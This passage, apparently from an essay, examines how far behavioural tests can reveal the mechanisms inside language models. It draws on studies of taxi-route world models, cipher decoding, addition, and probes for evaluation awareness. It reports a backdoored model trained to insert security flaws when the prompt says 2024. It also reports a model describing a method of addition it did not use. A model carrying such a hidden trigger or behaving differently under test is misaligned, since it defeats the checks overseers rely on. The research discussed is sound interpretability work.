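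But poor inputs can't explain all of it. The analysis of the chip's wiring used no inputs, yet the groups of transistors it produced meant nothing until someone who understood circuits recognised them. Better inputs would also have left a lot to interpret. If the chip had added all 65,536 possible pairs of one-byte numbers, some wire would have been on exactly when the lowest digits produced a carry, but an investigator would have noticed this only if she had thought to check for carries.

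The closest parallel to testing a language model would be a trial with good inputs and no hypothesis, which Jonas and Kording did not run. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether being free to choose inputs can make up for not having a hypothesis.

### Scores without a hypothesis

The claim that behavioural testers often lack a structural hypothesis is true of *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The people who write a benchmark normally have an idea of which ability they want to measure, but not of which parts the model might use. A benchmark also usually reports only the share of questions that a model gets right. This discards most of the evidence, because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to get 80 questions right out of 100.

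*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the problems with drawing conclusions from such scores. Two models can give the same answers although one relies on features that still work on other data and the other on a shortcut. Even one copy of a benchmark in the training text can raise a model's score, and scores often reach their maximum long before models have the wider ability people care about. These are good reasons not to infer a mechanism from a benchmark, although most benchmarks were never meant for that.

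Other behavioural tests start with a definite hypothesis, and the argument's second premise does not describe them.

### A street map as the hypothesis

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as north, north-west and east. The models learned to predict the next turn without receiving a map.

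The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. To track a journey, a model would need to represent the taxi's current intersection and its destination, which makes about 21 million states. Vafa and colleagues trained models on three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances (as traffic might cause), and random walks.

The models did very well on standard measures. Between 96% and 99% of their routes between new pairs of places were valid, and their top-ranked turn was almost always legal. But legal moves can be very easy to find. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with 1,000 spaces, until the grid is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

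Vafa and colleagues therefore used the Myhill–Nerode idea of comparing histories by their continuations. They counted a model as accepting a continuation if it gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. They then ran two tests:

- *Compression.* Two different routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination. Exactly the same continuations are legal after both, so the model should accept the same ones. The pair scores 1 if it does and 0 if a difference appears.
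- *Distinction.* Two routes lead to different states, so some continuations are legal after one but not after the other. *Recall* is the share of these that the model also accepts after one route and rejects after the other. *Precision* is the share of the differences in the model's responses that are real differences on the map.

| Training routes | Highest-ranked turn is legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
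|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A model that followed the true map would score 1 on every measure. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not be drawn without one. This map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Scattered errors did not seem to explain this, because when they corrupted correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

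The faults mattered when journeys included detours. Without detours, 99% of the journeys by the model trained on shortest routes were valid. This fell to 66% when the researchers gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn the model rated least likely, and to 6% when the chance was 10%. The random-walk model did far better, but its success rate still fell to 51% when the chance was 75%.

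They ran similar tests on general-purpose language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" together give the same arrangement as "A is in seat 1" and "C is in seat 3", so any further statement should be equally acceptable after either pair. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, which measures whether a model treats such equivalent descriptions alike. Newer models may well do better, but the result shows that a model can solve all the puzzles without doing this reliably.

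### What was inside the taxi model

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were very far from recovering the true street map. Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found a highly accurate map.

They averaged the model's internal activity over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for each one. They could tell where the taxi was from these patterns with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then tested whether the model used the patterns. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its current intersection with the pattern for another intersection that was also one move from the destination, but in a different direction. In 200 trials, the model chose the correct turn for the substituted intersection 93% of the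 time. It did so 8% of the time when they used the patterns of random intersections, and never without an edit.

The model's trouble was keeping track of its position. Its patterns for 4,516 intersections overlap, because most of the variation among them lies in only 244 dimensions. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may then choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happened mostly on long journeys, when the destination was still far away. The training routes typically began nine moves from the destination, so they included very few such situations. The places in the mapping test were typically 32 moves apart.

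Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The model's internal activity gave the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed. The failures came from the difficulty of the long continuations. Moving the destination further away while keeping the initial routes the same reduced the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167.

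As a final check, they strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout each journey. The share of journeys with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. With frequent detours, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so the change removed only about a quarter of the failures. Losing track of position clearly explains some of these failures, but perhaps not all of them.

The original tests still have value. Vafa and colleagues defined recovery by which routes a model accepts, and by that definition the failure was real. Their distinction test had also separated the random-walk model from the other two, and Beckmann and colleagues found much poorer internal maps in those two. They could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The mistake was to infer a model's internal map from its incoherent routes. To produce legal routes, a model needs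 an accurate map, a reliable estimate of its position and a way of using both, so a bad route shows that at least one of these failed, but not which.

Researchers have continued to use the tests. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) limits its evaluation to routes of up to 50 steps, partly to reduce the chance of mistaking trouble with planning long journeys for a faulty map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a different way of training on shortest routes makes a model more robust to detours. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) repeatedly fits a model to small artificial data sets and checks whether what it learns from them respects the states of a proposed world, such as one governed by Newton's laws. This test also needs a hypothesis, and it requires more than black-box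 access because the investigator has to train the model further.

### Predicting errors from the training task

A behavioural test can also be based on a hypothesis about how a system came about. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, so McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, expected them to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

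Decoding a simple cipher is such a task. In *rot-13*, the writer moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and only one message fits any given ciphertext. McCoy and colleagues describe the model's problem using Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last factor is how probable the output is as ordinary text. It makes no difference to a perfect decoder, because P(input | output) is zero for every message except the right one, but it does affect a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly. Suppose the model's P(input | output) is 0.6 for the right message and 0.4 for a wrong one, but the wrong message is ten times as common in ordinary text. Multiplying the two factors gives a ratio of 0.6 to 4, so the wrong message gets about 87% of the probability.

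McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found clear effects of the kind they expected. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

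These models are old now, and the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found the same pattern in OpenAI's o1, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. o1 also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

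McCoy and colleagues could therefore predict performance on new kinds of input, which is more than a benchmark score allows. But they place their analysis at Marr's top level and do not claim that a model calculates the two factors separately. A model might decode the letters unreliably and then choose a plausible sentence, or it might recognise whole words in their enciphered form. Either process would produce more mistakes on unlikely sentences, so the hypothesis explains why the errors occur but does not identify the steps that produce them.

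### Choosing and repeating inputs

Language models differ from the chip in some ways that help investigators, contrary to the argument's third premise. Investigators can try any prompt, including pairs of prompts that differ in one word. They can also start afresh each time, since a model with fixed weights and no stored memory carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. By contrast, the first press of a button on Moore's box with the lamp could destroy the evidence, and a human subject remembers earlier trials. If the service reports probabilities, one run can provide information that would otherwise take many repetitions to collect.

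Repeating a behavioural test requires access to the same version of the model. McCoy and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 reversed word lists much better on its chat website than through the API, which they had used for their experiments.

These advantages would have prevented some of the errors on the chip, but an investigator still has to decide which prompts to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens. Researchers could search systematically for the rules of bank cards and caches because they had first reduced the possible inputs to a few types. That reduction was part of their structural hypothesis, and the method for recovering ReLU networks also needed a structural hypothesis.

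Language models can also be less orderly than a chip. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that models sometimes follow different, seemingly arbitrary procedures for variations of the same task. An investigator who works out how a model handles one kind of prompt could therefore be wrong about one that looks almost the same.

### Asking the model how it works

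Researchers can ask a language model how it adds, which they can't do with a microprocessor. The answer can tell them about the model's dispositions, as when the models with planted preferences reported roughly how they weighted different attributes. It is much less reliable as a description of a mechanism.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses parallel routes. One estimates the sum, and another works out that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 fits. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1.

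The explanation describes a correct way to add and leads to the right answer, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it. A likely cause of the mismatch is that the training text contains many explanations of carrying but none of what happens inside this model. The model learned to explain addition from different evidence than it used to learn to add.

One example does not show that models' explanations of their own workings are always wrong. If a model writes out each step of a long calculation and uses the written digits in later steps, its text is part of the process that leads to the answer. An investigator would still have to check that the written steps affect the result, however fluent the explanation is.

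### Inside and outside measures of test awareness

A model might also contain information that does not appear in its answers. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) looked in 11 models for one example, *evaluation awareness*, which here means information that distinguishes a test from ordinary use.

Manek compared the models' internal activity on prompts labelled as evaluations with their activity on prompts labelled as ordinary use. He took the average difference as a direction and measured how well activity along it separated 400 other items, half of each kind. The measure, *AUROC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen item of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen item of the other. A value of 0.5 means no separation. Manek took the best value from any layer. He also asked each model to classify the same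 items.

| Model | Internal separation (AUROC) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
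| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.694 | 51.5% |

Manek concludes that the internal signal is generally stronger than the outward one. The smallest Llama model had the clearest internal separation, but its answers were no better than guesses, and only 60% of them were usable.

But the two columns are not on the same scale. If the internal scores for each kind of item followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.792 would correspond to about 72% accuracy, still far above the 47.5% that the same model achieved in its answers. An AUROC of 0.660 would correspond to about 61%, which is what the 9-billion-weight Gemma model achieved in its answers, and the smallest Gemma model answered more accurately than its internal score would suggest.

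A more serious problem is that the internal measure may detect something other than awareness of tests. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built 36 such directions for each model by combining different wordings of the evaluation prompt and the ordinary prompt. Across four Qwen models, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the scores. Larger models appeared more aware of tests with some wordings and less aware with others. Noël also points out that the 400 items differ in style, since those labelled as tests are artificial multiple-choice questions and the rest are real user requests. Directions unrelated to evaluation reproduced a large part of the published scores.

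A probe might therefore succeed by detecting a question's style, while the model fails because it does not connect that style with the word "evaluation". Manek's outward test also used only one wording. Given these results, it is unsafe to assume that a model's answers reveal every distinction in its internal activity, but the results don't establish that the models recognised tests and failed to say so. Nobody had deliberately built test awareness into the models, so there was no known answer against which to check either measure.

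### What behaviour can establish

Behavioural tests can establish that a model has an ability without recovering the mechanism behind it. If a model correctly adds several pairs of random 20-digit numbers without using a calculator, luck is not a plausible explanation, and neither is a memorised table of sums, since there are about 10⁴⁰ possible pairs. The test would show that the model has some general method for adding large numbers.

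Showing that a model lacks an ability or tendency is much harder than showing that it has one. Barez and colleagues describe a model that Evan Hubinger and others trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Any number of tests that gave the year as 2023 would miss the flaws. Barez and colleagues therefore think that verifying that something is absent requires mechanistic analysis, although they warn that such analysis is often incomplete.

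Behaviour can also count against a proposed mechanism. If GPT-4 had decoded ciphers by accurately moving each letter a fixed number of places, it would have done equally well on likely and unlikely sentences. It did not, so that account is false, though someone who saw only the model's successes might have believed it.

Addition is a more detailed example. A language model normally writes a sum from left to right, so it has to allow for a carry before it reaches the digits that cause it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models use a rule of thumb, checking only one digit ahead for a carry. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the units. A model that looks no further than the tens can't tell whether the answer begins with 3 or 4.

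This kind of uncertainty affects 10% of columns when adding two numbers with random digits, and 20% when adding three, because the next column can then pass on a carry of 1 or 2. A person who carried digits correctly would not find these sums especially difficult, so a model whose errors are concentrated on them isn't reliably using the school method. Baeumel and colleagues report that the rule of thumb works fairly well for two numbers but fails with more, and that it sets an upper limit on the models' performance. They used probes of internal activity as well as the pattern of errors, so the discovery wasn't purely behavioural, but anyone could check the predicted errors from the models' answers alone.

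Without a structural hypothesis, behavioural tests therefore give little reason to believe in any particular mechanism, even when the researcher can choose prompts freely. Tests guided by a good hypothesis can rule out some mechanisms, and for small systems such as cache policies they have recovered a rule. The microprocessor study does not show that this is impossible for a language model, but none of the tests described here has recovered the full method behind a large model's answers from behaviour alone.

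### Several explanations from the inside

A defender of behavioural testing could reply that this is an unfair standard, because researchers who examine models' internals don't find unique explanations either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation.

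They found many explanations that passed the usual tests. Different circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the network's internal causes and effects, and one algorithm could match different parts of its activity. For example, one algorithm for "A or B, but not both" checks whether at least one is true and then excludes the case where both are. Another checks separately for "A without B" and "B without A". A researcher might find internal signals that fit either algorithm.

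Larger models present a similar difficulty. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* concludes that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues instead described Claude's addition in terms of estimates and last digits. Both accounts may be correct, since the models are different. The accounts may also overlap, because on a helix that turns once every ten numbers, the height gives a number's approximate size and the angle gives its last digit.

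Internal measurements may also have little to do with performance. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, used probes to reconstruct the grammatical structure of sentences from the activity of 32 models. They then gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which it assigned a higher probability. If the probes had measured the knowledge the models relied on, models with better probe scores should have assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability more often.

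Probe scores did not predict the models' accuracy on grammatical tests to any significant extent. The best of the three grammar probes accounted for about 5% of the variation in overall accuracy, which could easily have been due to chance. In some of the harder examples, the choice depended on a link between two words, such as a subject and its verb. The probe's success at finding that link matched the model's success at choosing correctly only 40–60% of the time. Probe scores did predict accuracy for one group of grammatical rules, those for words such as "himself" and "herself". But scores from a probe designed to ignore grammar could also correlate strongly with performance on a grammatical test. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that targeted tests of behaviour are still the best way to measure what models know about grammar.

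These findings are a good reason not to treat a probe's output as the mechanism, but they do not support the claim that behaviour alone can recover one. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, the competing explanations reproduced the network's behaviour, so an investigator without access to the internals would have had at least as many explanations to choose from.

The findings also apply to some internal methods more than others. Agarwal and colleagues only measured whether information was present in a model's activity. Beckmann and colleagues changed the activity of the taxi model, which then turned as if it were at a different intersection. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses its map, though more than one detailed account of the map could still fit the result.
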